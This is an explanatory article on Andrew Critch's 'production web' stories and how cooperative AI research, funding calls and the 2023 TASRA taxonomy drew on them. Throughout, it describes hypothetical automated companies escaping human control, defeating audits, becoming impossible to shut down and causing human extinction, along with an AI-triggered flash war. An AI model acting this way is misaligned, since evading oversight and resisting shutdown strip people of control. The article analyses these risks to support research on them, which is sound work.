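# How cooperative AI and multi-agent risk research has used the production web stories

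## The production web stories and the research they called for

The production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that supply each other with everything they need and can run without human input. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) told several stories in which such a network forms, slips out of human control and eventually leaves people without the means to live, although no single AI system or company causes the disaster. He published them on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. According to his forum profile, Critch had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and his research interests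 included race dynamics between companies and nations.

Writers on AI risk call a world multipolar when it has many powerful AI-enabled actors and none dominates, and unipolar when one does. Many well-known accounts of AI catastrophe are unipolar, in which one system outgrows everything else and takes over. The 2021 stories described how a multipolar catastrophe could happen. Later work on cooperative AI, which is research on building AI systems that help people, machines and institutions solve cooperation problems, raises similar concerns, as do studies of risks from groups of AI agents. In 2023, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold the story in a taxonomy of societal-scale risks. It is less clear whether anyone has turned the stories into problems researchers can work on, or whether they have mostly served as a reason to care about multipolar risks.

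### The management-first story

The first version begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines natural language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistant software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that keep people in charge of most decisions begin to fall behind, which pushes the remaining companies to automate too.

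The companies that have automated furthest respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, and a small economy grows up among them, trading in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins it, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. The companies can then buy whatever they need from one another. One of them also develops an assistant for engineers, which can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers and given them very generous retirement packages.

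Loosely speaking, each company maximises production in its sector. Its actual objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that were trained during the early software boom to yield productive business practices. People at first see little wrong with this, because goods and services are abundant and very cheap. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. Governments struggle to work out how anyone produces so much so cheaply. They also have no grounds to act under antitrust policy, which is based on consumer welfare, because consumers are doing very well. Even board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

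By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, and nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer need human goodwill and do less and less for people. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which matter to humans but not to machines, are depleted until humans die out.

Nobody in this account attacks anyone, and almost every early step benefits whoever takes it. Critch wrote several paragraphs on how the software spreads and the companies link up, but only one sentence on how the land, water and oxygen disappear. He gave no growth rate or market share for any step of this version.

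In one of the other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves while strict regulators lose ground to lax ones. In a third, software organisations trading in a new digital currency go through most of the same events in little more than a year. Critch varied who does what, in which order and how fast, to show that the outcome does not depend on these details.

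### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning one that continues when something disturbs individual participants and does not depend on who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people take the front and choose the route at different times, while the rest follow. Critch notes that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to detach that friend. Similarly, aligning one AI system (getting it to do what a person or institution wants) or shutting down one company would not stop a production web, and might be harder than changing the structure around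 it.

The comparison is imperfect because the walkers all want dinner, whereas no human in the production web wants its outcome. Nobody wants the outcome of the "flash war", another story in the post, either. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's detection system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The result is the same whether the system retaliates by itself or a human team acts on its false alarm. Critch identified the practice of deterring threats with threats as the process behind both variants.

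In the economic stories, the corresponding process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch described it as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations from a course. When a company keeps a slow human step, faster rivals take its business, and it automates the step or shrinks. The correction works the same way whether machines replace managers or engineers first. On this view, people could predict that machines will replace humans in production, and perhaps intervene, without knowing the order of events. He warned against treating the loop as an agent.

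Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch thanked for input on the concept and who commented on the forum as tkgilbert, put it in terms of markets. He argued that roles such as producer and consumer explain the important decisions better than the particular firms that fill them, so an analyst should ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. He thought the most likely route to a multipolar disaster was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms. That fits the management-first story fairly well, because the antitrust rules in that story fail when prices are low.

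All of this depends on how strong the pressure is, and the most useful criticism of the post on that point came from an admirer, Adam Shimi. In a review that LessWrong's organisers reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023), he ranked it among the most important posts ever written on AI doom scenarios and wrote that he made everyone he mentored study it. The forum's voters put it twentieth in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). When another reader asked which parts he found imperfect, Shimi replied that almost all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and always does. Actual economies contain big companies that stay inefficient for a long time, and customers who object to what a company is doing. He expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

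The objection casts more doubt on how quickly competition would drive automation than on whether it would. Even if a large firm survives for decades with slow human managers, its competitors still face pressure to automate. But in the stories, automation has to outrun regulators, courts and boards, and a weaker loop would give all of them years to react. The version with strict and lax regulators partly accounts for this, since people there do resist, and their countries loosen the rules or lose significance. But that outcome also assumes that the competitive pressure is strong. Critch supported this assumption with an appeal to readers, saying that anyone who finds the stories easy to picture probably finds such market forces realistic.

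### Two kinds of intervention

Critch gave two explanations of the extinction in his stories, which he considered compatible. In the first, which focuses on the agents, many of them destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. The natural remedy is to ensure that every agent has suitably strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. In the second, which focuses on the process, competitive pressure caused people to lose control and then to die out. The natural remedy is to reduce that pressure and introduce ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative and less competitive. Critch called both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. Some readers soon objected that the software in the stories is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that aligning each system with its own users would by itself prevent most disasters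 of this kind.

Under the second remedy, competitive pressure should fall to a "tolerable level", but Critch did not say what that level is for any industry. He left this for further work, along with the question of what an industry's stakeholders would need to see before they accepted a new mechanism as more cooperative than the present one. He also did not propose a way to measure competitive pressure. It could mean how quickly a company loses customers when it keeps a human involved in a decision, or how much profit it gives up by doing so. A policy may lower one without changing the other, so nobody can tell whether the remedy has worked without first choosing between them.

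"More cooperative" is no easier to define. The companies in the production web cooperate extremely well with each other, which lets them do without people. A mechanism that made bargaining between automated firms easier could therefore strengthen the web. Four months before the 2021 post, Critch had warned in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that research on cooperation between AI systems might help fleets of machines collude to the exclusion of humans. The post contains no test for distinguishing cooperation that protects people from cooperation that excludes them.

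### The call for technical work

In the post, Critch worried that almost no researchers thought in technical terms about both existential risk from AI and agent-agnostic phenomena. A large and growing group thought technically about the second. It included people in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and where researchers were already studying alliances, tragedies of the commons and the emergence of language. Among those who worried about existential risk, he thought, mostly people in the humanities and social sciences noticed agent-agnostic processes, and too little of that attention reached the people who build AI. His main example of work spanning both areas was "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a 2020 paper by the governance researcher Allan Dafoe and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind.

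In 2021 Critch recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning as a place to begin thinking and learning about these processes, not as a field whose progress would itself make people safer. In a 2020 post he had scored ten research areas, by his own account subjectively, for how much contributions to them would help existential safety. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, got 7, and work on the accountability of machine learning systems got 8. His later recommendation is consistent with the 6 out of 10 he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning for educational value, since it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make a multi-agent system behave well. Someone who read only the 2021 post could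 easily miss this distinction.

The 2020 post also argues that technical work can help governments regulate technology companies. Governments can more easily demand something once computer scientists have shown that it is feasible, and companies can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away rather than one. So Critch urged researchers to anticipate such demands and publish early solutions. One of his later stories shows a limit of this theory. In the version where banks automate, regulators order the companies to report in detail on their spending and on how their business objectives will benefit society. The plan fails because some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and the strict countries give way. Better reporting tools would not have prevented this, but an agreement between the countries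 might have.

The post's remarks on the fast stories are the closest it comes to instructions for research. Machines make a larger share of the decisions in those stories, so a computer scientist has a better chance of specifying completely what happens. Critch suggested that some AI researchers might start from a fast story, find out how to prevent it, and then see what changes when humans carry out some of the steps more slowly. He did not do this himself. He had chosen to present problems before solutions, and he defended the choice in advance: "Bad things can happen even if you don't know how to stop them." He believed the problems were tractable but did not expect the post to convince anyone of that. He was right that a danger can be real before anyone has a remedy. But a problem can also lack a solution because nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to solve, and the missing "tolerable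 level" is an example.

### A yardstick for later uses

To compare how later authors used the stories, this reference distinguishes citation, retelling and translation. Critch did not propose these categories. Authors cite the stories when their reference list includes one of Critch's texts. They retell the stories when they narrate the production web again, with or without changes. They translate the stories when they turn them into a research problem, which here means a question with a specified system, a defined failure, a quantity to measure and a result that would count as progress.

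The 2021 stories do not meet the last standard. They describe a system only loosely, and they contain two failures, the loss of human control and the later extinction, without specifying when the first has happened. They also offer nothing to measure. A researcher could turn them into a modest experiment by simulating a market of automated firms and counting it as failure when the firms no longer buy anything from people. The researcher would measure how many trading rounds pass before that point under different market rules. A rule would count as progress if it postponed the point without cutting output by more than a stated amount. Such a simulation would leave out most of what makes the stories frightening, but it could show which rules delay the failure.

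Authors can cite Critch without translating any part of his stories into their own work, and some may work on the same problem without having read him. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence because the central idea is older than the post. Critch credited the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with the "ascended economy" of 2016, a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. He also noted that his fastest version of the story strongly resembles Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac". A later account of a self-sufficient machine economy could draw on either of these, so a claim that it draws on the production web needs a supporting citation or acknowledgement.

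## Cooperative AI research agendas before and after the stories

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the agenda that gave cooperative AI its name, predates the production web stories and so cannot have drawn on them. It is dated 15 December 2020, three and a half months before Critch published the stories, and its first draft goes back to August 2019. Critch praised the paper as a rare meeting of existential-risk thinking and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and was also pleased by who had written it. He described all of them except Dafoe, who directed a governance research centre at Oxford, as DeepMind researchers with strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he singled out Joel Leibo, who was not on DeepMind's safety team, and hoped for more such crossovers.

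Critch also had some influence on the agenda, but through earlier texts. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger asked in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* how technical AI research could pay more attention to humanity's survival. Dafoe and colleagues mention ARCHES in a footnote as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation. They also cite a 2019 mathematical paper of Critch's on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code, and they thank him along with some two dozen other people. ARCHES contains a precursor of the stories, since by Critch's account it treats unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction caused by automation. Dafoe and colleagues do not mention this in the footnote, which points readers to related work, and no argument in the agenda depends on ARCHES.

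Dafoe and colleagues had a different complaint from Critch's, that AI researchers spent too much effort on games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and an agent cannot learn to cooperate. To check, they compared how papers in several fields cite multi-agent research. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15% of those citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They wanted more work on mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash, and used self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness to illustrate the need.

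They also described getting an AI system to do what its own principal wants as a "vertical" coordination problem, and left it largely to alignment researchers. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that all count, and it takes the agents' fundamental preferences as given. The agenda therefore covers the competition between the companies in Critch's production web, but mostly not their opaque objectives.

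### Four capabilities and the steps they could interrupt

Dafoe and colleagues organised the field around four things agents need in order to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each is relevant to a different step of the stories, though Dafoe and colleagues did not apply the list to a runaway economy.

They define understanding as an agent adequately taking into account the consequences of its actions, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind others' behavior. In one of their examples, two researchers would both gain from working on the same problem, but one does not know the other's preference and chooses a different problem out of caution. They suggest that trusted AI advisers could help people foresee the consequences of their actions. In the management-first story, such advisers would be most useful when board members can no longer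 tell whether their companies still serve people. The advisers would have to be available early, because by the time everyone in the story understands the danger, the facilities are too well defended for the knowledge to help.

Research on communication is relevant to the point in the stories where the companies abandon human-run banks and auditors lose their paper trail. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let the owner of information permit one narrow use of it while otherwise keeping it private, so that researchers can, for example, analyse health records without seeing them. An automated company might use similar methods to prove to an auditor what share of its output people buy, without revealing its trade secrets. Letting inspectors read the companies' messages would probably achieve less, because the languages that artificial agents develop among themselves usually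 lack basic features of human language. Better communication can also do harm, as in Critch's fastest story, where software organisations run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, selected to make those companies readier to sign deals.

The case for commitment rests on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two competing firms each decide whether to keep people in charge of important decisions, with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for the game. If both keep people, each gets 1. If both automate, each gets 0. If only one automates, it gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Whatever its rival does, each firm does better by automating, although both would prefer that neither did. Talking cannot solve this, because both firms already know everything relevant. But if one firm can bind itself to keep people if and only if the other does, the other firm faces a choice between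 1 and 0, and keeps them as well.

The companies in the production web do not seem to be in this game, at least while a promise could still matter, because they prosper together as they automate. If each firm got 2 instead of 0 from mutual automation, neither would want a commitment device to prevent it, and the loss would fall on people outside the game. Commitment looks more promising between governments. In the version of the story with strict and lax regulators, each country loses business if it alone is strict. Dafoe and colleagues describe a compact among American states that have promised to award their electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. Countries could adopt reporting rules for automated companies on the same terms, so that no country would have to go first. The rules would need to wait until the countries that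 would gain most from staying out had joined.

Institutions, which Dafoe and colleagues define broadly as the rules that structure behaviour, come closest to what Critch wanted. He described preventing unsafe RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome. Dafoe and colleagues also cover mechanism design, and they recommend that researchers sometimes take the perspective of a social planner, who looks for ways to steer a whole population towards a better equilibrium. A planner could work on the competitive pressure itself, for instance by giving antitrust authorities a standard other than consumer welfare. But the planner also has to be able to enforce the rule. In the story with automated banks, governments find that they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war.

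One of the agenda's more ambitious proposals is that people could state what they want from an institution and let an AI system design it. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the result might be less simple and interpretable, and ask how much of our attachment to democratic procedures depends on those qualities. The proposal looks risky in the production web's economy, where companies already pursue objectives that nobody can understand. Making the regulator just as hard to understand would remove one of the few remaining checks on them.

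### Cooperation that leaves people out

Dafoe and colleagues share Critch's worry that cooperation can shut people out, and warn more generally that it can harm anyone outside the cooperating group, as when criminals build reputation systems on the dark web or bidders rig an auction. They nevertheless hypothesize that large, broadly distributed increases in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall.

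They give three reasons. First, cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. Second, gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as training both chess players leaves the balance of skill about the same. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better in evolution and history than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, as in the shifts from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to states.

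The historical argument offers little reassurance here, because a network of automated companies is also a large cooperative structure that outperforms smaller ones. But the stories do not refute the hypothesis, because it covers only *broadly distributed* increases. In the stories, companies become able to negotiate faster and more inventively than any person, and people gain nothing comparable. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on who gains what, and call this an important open question. The production web would be a good test case for that question, since the people who lose control are also customers who benefit for years.

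Critch wanted less competitive pressure, while Dafoe and colleagues stress how much good competition does by rewarding effort, revealing private information and allocating resources. They also worry that pricing algorithms could learn to collude. An agreement among firms to keep slow human managers would raise costs, and consumers would probably pay some of them. A competition authority might see it as a cartel. Permitting that agreement while banning price-fixing requires a way to tell protective restraint from collusion, and neither text supplies one.

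### Bargaining and threats

Jesse Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with future suffering on an enormous scale, is older still. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* began to appear on LessWrong in December 2019 and came out as a report in 2020. It focuses on catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, especially threats. The Center reasons that an agent trying to extort something from people with altruistic values has a motive to threaten suffering, and that somebody may carry out such a threat.

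One example in the agenda shows what a solution would look like. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each would lose *c* by fighting. On average, war gives the first country *pd* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust a simulator that estimates *p* correctly, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Their expected shares of the territory stay the same, and each avoids losing *c*. This works only if the loser honours the result, so much of the agenda concerns credible promises. It also covers "surrogate goals", in which an agent commits to act as if it had a different goal when threatened, so that the threat does not endanger what it really values.

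This research is more relevant to Critch's flash war, in which two countries deter each other with threats of annihilation, than to the production web. The companies in the production web rarely need to threaten anyone, and in the fastest version they bargain very well. Three software organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. When one starts expanding faster than the others, they avoid a conflict by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Like the two countries with the simulator, they avoid the destruction of a war, but humanity still dies out. Better bargaining between the machines would not have helped people, who took no part in it.

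Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, commented on the agenda well before the stories appeared. He thought its priorities made sense for someone who considers extreme suffering far worse than extinction. For others, he expected more from technical work aimed at "an amoral AI system that doesn't care about you", a description that fits the production web companies fairly well. Another reader replied that parts of the agenda also apply to amoral AI systems, such as its question of when people who interact with an AI agent come to believe its commitments. Shah still expected less from those parts than from other research. The Center on Long-Term Risk later argued that more cooperative AI systems would benefit everyone with an interest in the long-run future, and cited the Cooperative AI agenda and ARCHES as work with other motives.

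### Agendas and funding calls since 2021

In May 2021, about five weeks after the stories, Dafoe and several colleagues argued for cooperative AI in a comment in *Nature*, written for a general scientific readership. The stories had little time to shape the comment, given how long a journal takes to edit and print an article. "Foundations of Cooperative AI", by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, followed in 2023 and set out a programme for the game theory of advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which makes research grants in the field, was already funding this line of work. Its grant of 500,000 dollars to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, for work on the foundations of decision and game theory, began in 2021.

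The Cooperative AI Foundation's later calls for proposals show more clearly what research it would fund. *Research Grants 2025* gave the highest priority to understanding and evaluating AI systems' capabilities and tendencies that matter for cooperation. The Foundation wrote that the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and that it would generally not consider work on aligning one artificial agent with one person. Dafoe and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction in 2020 between horizontal and vertical problems. Grants were modest, with a median of about 150,000 pounds.

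The call departed from the 2020 agenda in one respect. Dafoe and colleagues had used self-driving cars as their main near-term example. Five years later, the Foundation said it was less excited about narrow applications such as coordination between autonomous vehicles, and asked for work with a clear path to very large effects on humanity. That brings its interests closer to Critch's. But its examples of such work were tools for collective decision-making that could serve vast populations, and research on avoiding severe conflict involving AI systems, including military ones. They did not include a self-sufficient economy that stops serving people. The production web fits the Foundation's description of an important failure only if people count as one of the parties, since companies that all maximise production and trade smoothly with one another have no trouble cooperating.

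Funding grew in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced up to 10 million dollars for research on large populations of interacting agents, with individual grants of up to 1 million. ARIA is the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is based on the claim that making each model safe is not enough once different actors deploy agents on shared infrastructure. Its funders want ways to analyse "emergent collective dynamics" and to monitor and control growing networks of agents. They also ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem an applicant proposes to study.

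Much of this sounds like the 2021 post, whose central claim was that aligning or shutting down single systems might not stop a harmful process, but the funders mention neither that post nor the 2023 retelling when they describe their sources. They name three recent papers as inspiration: a Google DeepMind paper on general intelligence that emerges from networks of more limited systems, ARIA's programme thesis on trust between agents, and the Foundation's own 2025 report on multi-agent risks. They also list earlier work that includes Clifton's agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld, and ARCHES. ARCHES appears in a long list of references that supports no particular claim, much as it did in the 2020 footnote. The *Nature* comment is cited more specifically, for the opportunities that interacting agents create.

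The stories could have been useful to this call. As the funders summarise it, ARIA's thesis is that agents need infrastructure for making contracts securely, at scale and "without intermediaries", and that this can preserve pluralism. In the production web, the intermediaries are human-run banks, and the companies' decision to bypass those banks leaves auditors unable to see what is happening. Designers of such infrastructure could therefore ask which intermediaries slow agents down to no purpose and which give people their only view of what the agents are doing. They could test this by removing intermediaries one at a time from a simulated market and measuring how much of the trade an auditor can still reconstruct.

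### Readers on the forums

Critch's stories found most of their readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where well over a hundred posts and comments link to them, the latest from 2026. Judging by their titles, many of the linking posts are surveys of risk scenarios, reading lists and reflections on strategy, and one announces a contest for AI fables. Only two titles contain "multi-agent" ("The need for multi-agent experiments", from August 2024, and "Intro to Multi-Agent Safety", from April 2025). The Center on Long-Term Risk linked to the stories in its fundraising post for 2023. A link may credit an idea or only point newcomers to background reading, so none of these links shows that the stories changed anyone's research. The Center had already settled on cooperation and conflict as its subject about three years before that fundraiser.

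Adam Shimi admired the post but thought Eric Drexler had already had its main insight. Drexler's 2019 report pictured advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent, but Shimi thought it was so unreadable that nobody cared. On this view, Critch had made a neglected idea vivid. Another reviewer agreed that the post was well written and that some important problems do not depend on agency, but he called it a distraction because he thought the biggest problems do. Neither reviewer credited Critch with a new method for studying the idea.

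### Did the stories change the research?

Judging by the dates, the agendas had probably identified their research problems before the stories appeared. Dafoe and colleagues had set out their four capabilities by mid-2020, and Clifton had emphasised threats and credible commitment before that. The Foundation's preference for agents with different objectives continues a distinction made in the 2020 paper. The justification for the two funding calls does not rely on the production web, so for them, at least, it would be an overstatement to say that the stories provided even a vivid example.

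The case for the stories' influence has to rest on two later changes, the Foundation's turn towards very large consequences and the attention to whole populations of agents in 2026. Critch may have contributed to both. But the funders say they are attending to populations because companies and other actors are now deploying agents in shared settings, which would have been reason enough even if nobody had written the stories. The funders also need fiction less than they would have in 2021, because there are now real incidents to discuss. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post called "Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents".

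Critch's influence as a researcher is easier to document than the influence of his stories. Dafoe and colleagues cited his work before he wrote the stories, and the funders of the 2026 call still cited ARCHES five years after he published them. A call for research on an idea specific to the stories, such as the point at which automated companies no longer need human customers, would be much better evidence that the production web had changed what people work on.

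## The 2023 retelling in a taxonomy of societal-scale risks

Two years after the original post, Critch and Russell retold the production web in *TASRA* (2023) as one of several short stories about how AI could harm whole societies. Most research on such harms had focused on a single misaligned system, and Russell had earlier modelled humanity and its machines as one human and one machine. Critch and Russell now considered that picture too simple, because harm can also come from many systems interacting, or from people misusing systems that do what their users want.

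### Sorting harms by accountability

Critch and Russell took their method from safety engineers, who draw fault trees with the accident they want to avoid at the root and a condition to test at each branch. If the answers at each branch cover every possibility, so do the end points. Critch and Russell admit that a complete classification can still be useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose to classify risks by accountability because they thought it would help people see where new risks might emerge and which policies might work.

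The taxonomy's decision tree classifies harms that AI technology has caused on the scale of a society. If no unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm is Type 1 ("diffusion of responsibility"). Otherwise, the type depends on what the group expected and wanted. The harm is Type 2 ("bigger than expected") if the group expected no major impact, and Type 3 ("worse than expected") if it expected a major impact but no substantial risk. If the group foresaw the risk but did not want to hurt anyone, the harm is Type 4 ("willful indifference"). Deliberate harm is Type 5 when criminals cause it and Type 6 when states do.

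Type 1 is partly meant to catch any harms the other five types miss. It is also much broader than a robust agent-agnostic process, since a Type 1 harm only has to lack a single accountable creator and need not withstand interference. The 2010 flash crash, the paper's real-world example, counts as Type 1 although people stepped in and reversed the damage. The paper does not use the term "robust agent-agnostic process". Its reference list includes four papers that Critch wrote or co-wrote between 2016 and 2018, but neither the 2021 post nor ARCHES, so a reader can't tell from the paper that other versions of the production web story exist.

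Whether the story belongs under Type 1 depends on what counts as "the technology". Nobody created the network of companies as a whole, but a particular firm created each version of the management assistant. That firm presumably expected the assistant to change business and did not expect it to endanger anyone, which would make the harm Type 3. Critch and Russell acknowledge some overlap, remarking under Type 2 that the story also illustrates what can happen once people copy or modify an AI technology. The choice of type matters for regulation, because a regulator can demand better tests from the vendor if the harm is Type 3, but if it is Type 1, there may be no vendor whose tests would have revealed the danger.

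### From unfair hiring to a closed economy

Critch and Russell first tell a smaller story, in which employers use a free tool to predict whether applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts cannot find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same tool, so they suspect and arrest more of the unemployed, and social media posts about the arrests make the predictions even worse. The loop disempowers part of humanity, although nobody designed it. Critch and Russell then ask how the same thing could happen to everyone.

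The paper prepares the reader for the story with several comparisons. Algal blooms produce and consume without any human involvement, and can poison swimmers as a side effect. People built the oil industry and now find it very hard to regulate or shut down. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. The oil industry is the best documented case, but oil companies obstruct regulators with the help of people who profit from oil. A fully automated economy would need some other protection, and in the story it is protected because people depend on it, as the ants depend on the acacia.

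### What changed in the story

Story 1b mostly repeats the 2021 plot, with freight and logistics added to the industries that supply each other. The most important change is that each company now pursues a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, rather than loosely maximising production. Its software has learned these goals by imitating human business leaders.

The 2023 retelling partly answers readers who had objected that the software was misaligned in the ordinary sense. The assistants may have learned quite accurately what managers pursue at work, but that leaves out most of what managers care about as people. The answer is only partial because no executive wants to run out of oxygen, so an assistant that understood and acted on all of its user's preferences would still avoid the disaster.

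The new objectives also make it less obvious why the companies would abandon people. A company needs customers to have market share and admirers to have status. If these must be human, the companies have a reason to keep people content for longer than pure production-maximisers would. The plot requires that other automated companies can fill both roles, which would remove this reason, but Critch and Russell do not argue that they can.

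The 2023 retelling also changes the ending. In the 2021 version, nobody could shut the companies down, and humans died out. In the 2023 version, the facilities are again too secure and too necessary to stop, yet humanity then has to decide when and how to stop them physically. At best, people coordinate a shutdown and suffer decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies in a military-scale conflict, or die out before they can organise a defence. These claims are hard to reconcile unless "unable" to stop the facilities means unable to do so without unacceptable harm. On that reading, the retelling is more useful for policy than the original, because it treats loss of control as a matter of how much harm a shutdown would do, which grows as people come to depend on the companies. A government could estimate that harm for one industry long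 before anyone's survival was at stake.

The retelling also omits the companies' switch to digital currencies and the role of antitrust law, although auditors still fail because they have no paper trail they can read. Critch and Russell describe the harmful turn as just one way events could go, but they do not describe another. Without the variants from 2021, a reader could reasonably conclude that regulating management software would be enough.

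### The four-step analysis

Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it benefits its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI gradually, both because internal automation makes them faster and because they can complete deals faster with other fully automated companies.
3. People cannot agree when, or how much, to slow down or stop.
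4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them an incentive to protect human well-being, and they eventually do harm.

The second step improves on the 2021 post by separating two pressures, automation within companies and a preference for automated trading partners. Internal automation alone could produce fast companies that still sell mainly to people. The preference leads these companies to trade mainly with each other instead, and economists could measure it. If automated firms supplied 20% of what all buyers in an industry purchase but 50% of what automated buyers purchase, that gap would suggest a preference. Since automated suppliers are also cheaper, economists would have to compare suppliers that charge the same price to find out whether speed explains the gap. Critch and Russell don't propose such a measurement, but they describe the mechanism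 precisely enough for someone else to try one.

The fourth step is weaker. A company that no longer needs human workers or customers might still have human owners, legal duties, or an objective that gives some weight to people. The step allows for this, because it covers only incentives from production and consumption, but the harm then follows only with the further premise that law and ownership have also stopped working. In the story they have, because board members can no longer tell whom their companies serve and regulators cannot follow what the companies do. The summary leaves out this failure, although law and ownership are where a government would have the best chance of intervening.

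### Regulating algorithms like food

Critch and Russell derive a regulatory problem, an oversight problem and a technical problem from the two stories. The regulatory problem is that governments will eventually have to regulate algorithms, and how they interact with people, as they regulate food and drugs. Small amounts of lead in food can damage mental health over time even though no one notices the lead in a single meal, so regulators test products and require records. In 2023 the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms. Privacy laws in Europe and California might affect only where harmful algorithms run, unless other places adopted them. The 2021 version with strict and lax regulators made the same point.

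This is a policy goal rather than a research problem, and the comparison suits the hiring story better than the production web. Lead accumulates over many meals, but an inspector can find it in a single meal. An inspector who examined one automated company might find nothing wrong, because the danger is in the pattern of trade between companies. Critch and Russell acknowledge that audits of individual companies will not be enough.

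They have two suggestions for where to begin. One is to classify algorithms with something like the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard way of diagramming computer systems, including the points where people take part in a workflow. They do not say what a regulator should look for in such diagrams, but a test for a production web is not hard to devise. The regulator lists all the fully automated companies and removes any that needs an input no other company on the list can supply. Each removal may leave other companies without a supplier, so the regulator repeats the process until no more drop out. Any companies left on the list can supply each other with everything they need. The test has to count potential suppliers as well as current ones, because a company that buys lorries from a human-run factory today might switch to an automated one tomorrow. The regulator would be making progress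 if it found a group that was still one or two inputs short of independence.

A diagram of this kind would show the connections between companies but not their objectives, which are inside opaque networks of parameters. Critch and Russell address this problem under Type 4, in a story about a company whose automated testing learns to make users create problems for each other that only the company's products solve. An outside auditor cannot analyse the system and finds no fault. Critch and Russell's remedy is AI that people can interpret, and they cite research suggesting that such AI may perform almost as well. If it performed much worse, a company in a production web that adopted it would lose business to its rivals.

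They also suggest that companies file auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. They quote a proposal by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, to require reports on large computing clusters, training runs and models, with example thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations and 100 billion parameters. These thresholds are definite, but a production web could consist of companies that run software they bought, without training anything or owning many chips. Reports on communications would be more informative because they could reveal that automated companies deal more and more with each other, although an overseer still could not tell whether a factory makes food or more factories.

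### Overseeing the algorithmic economy

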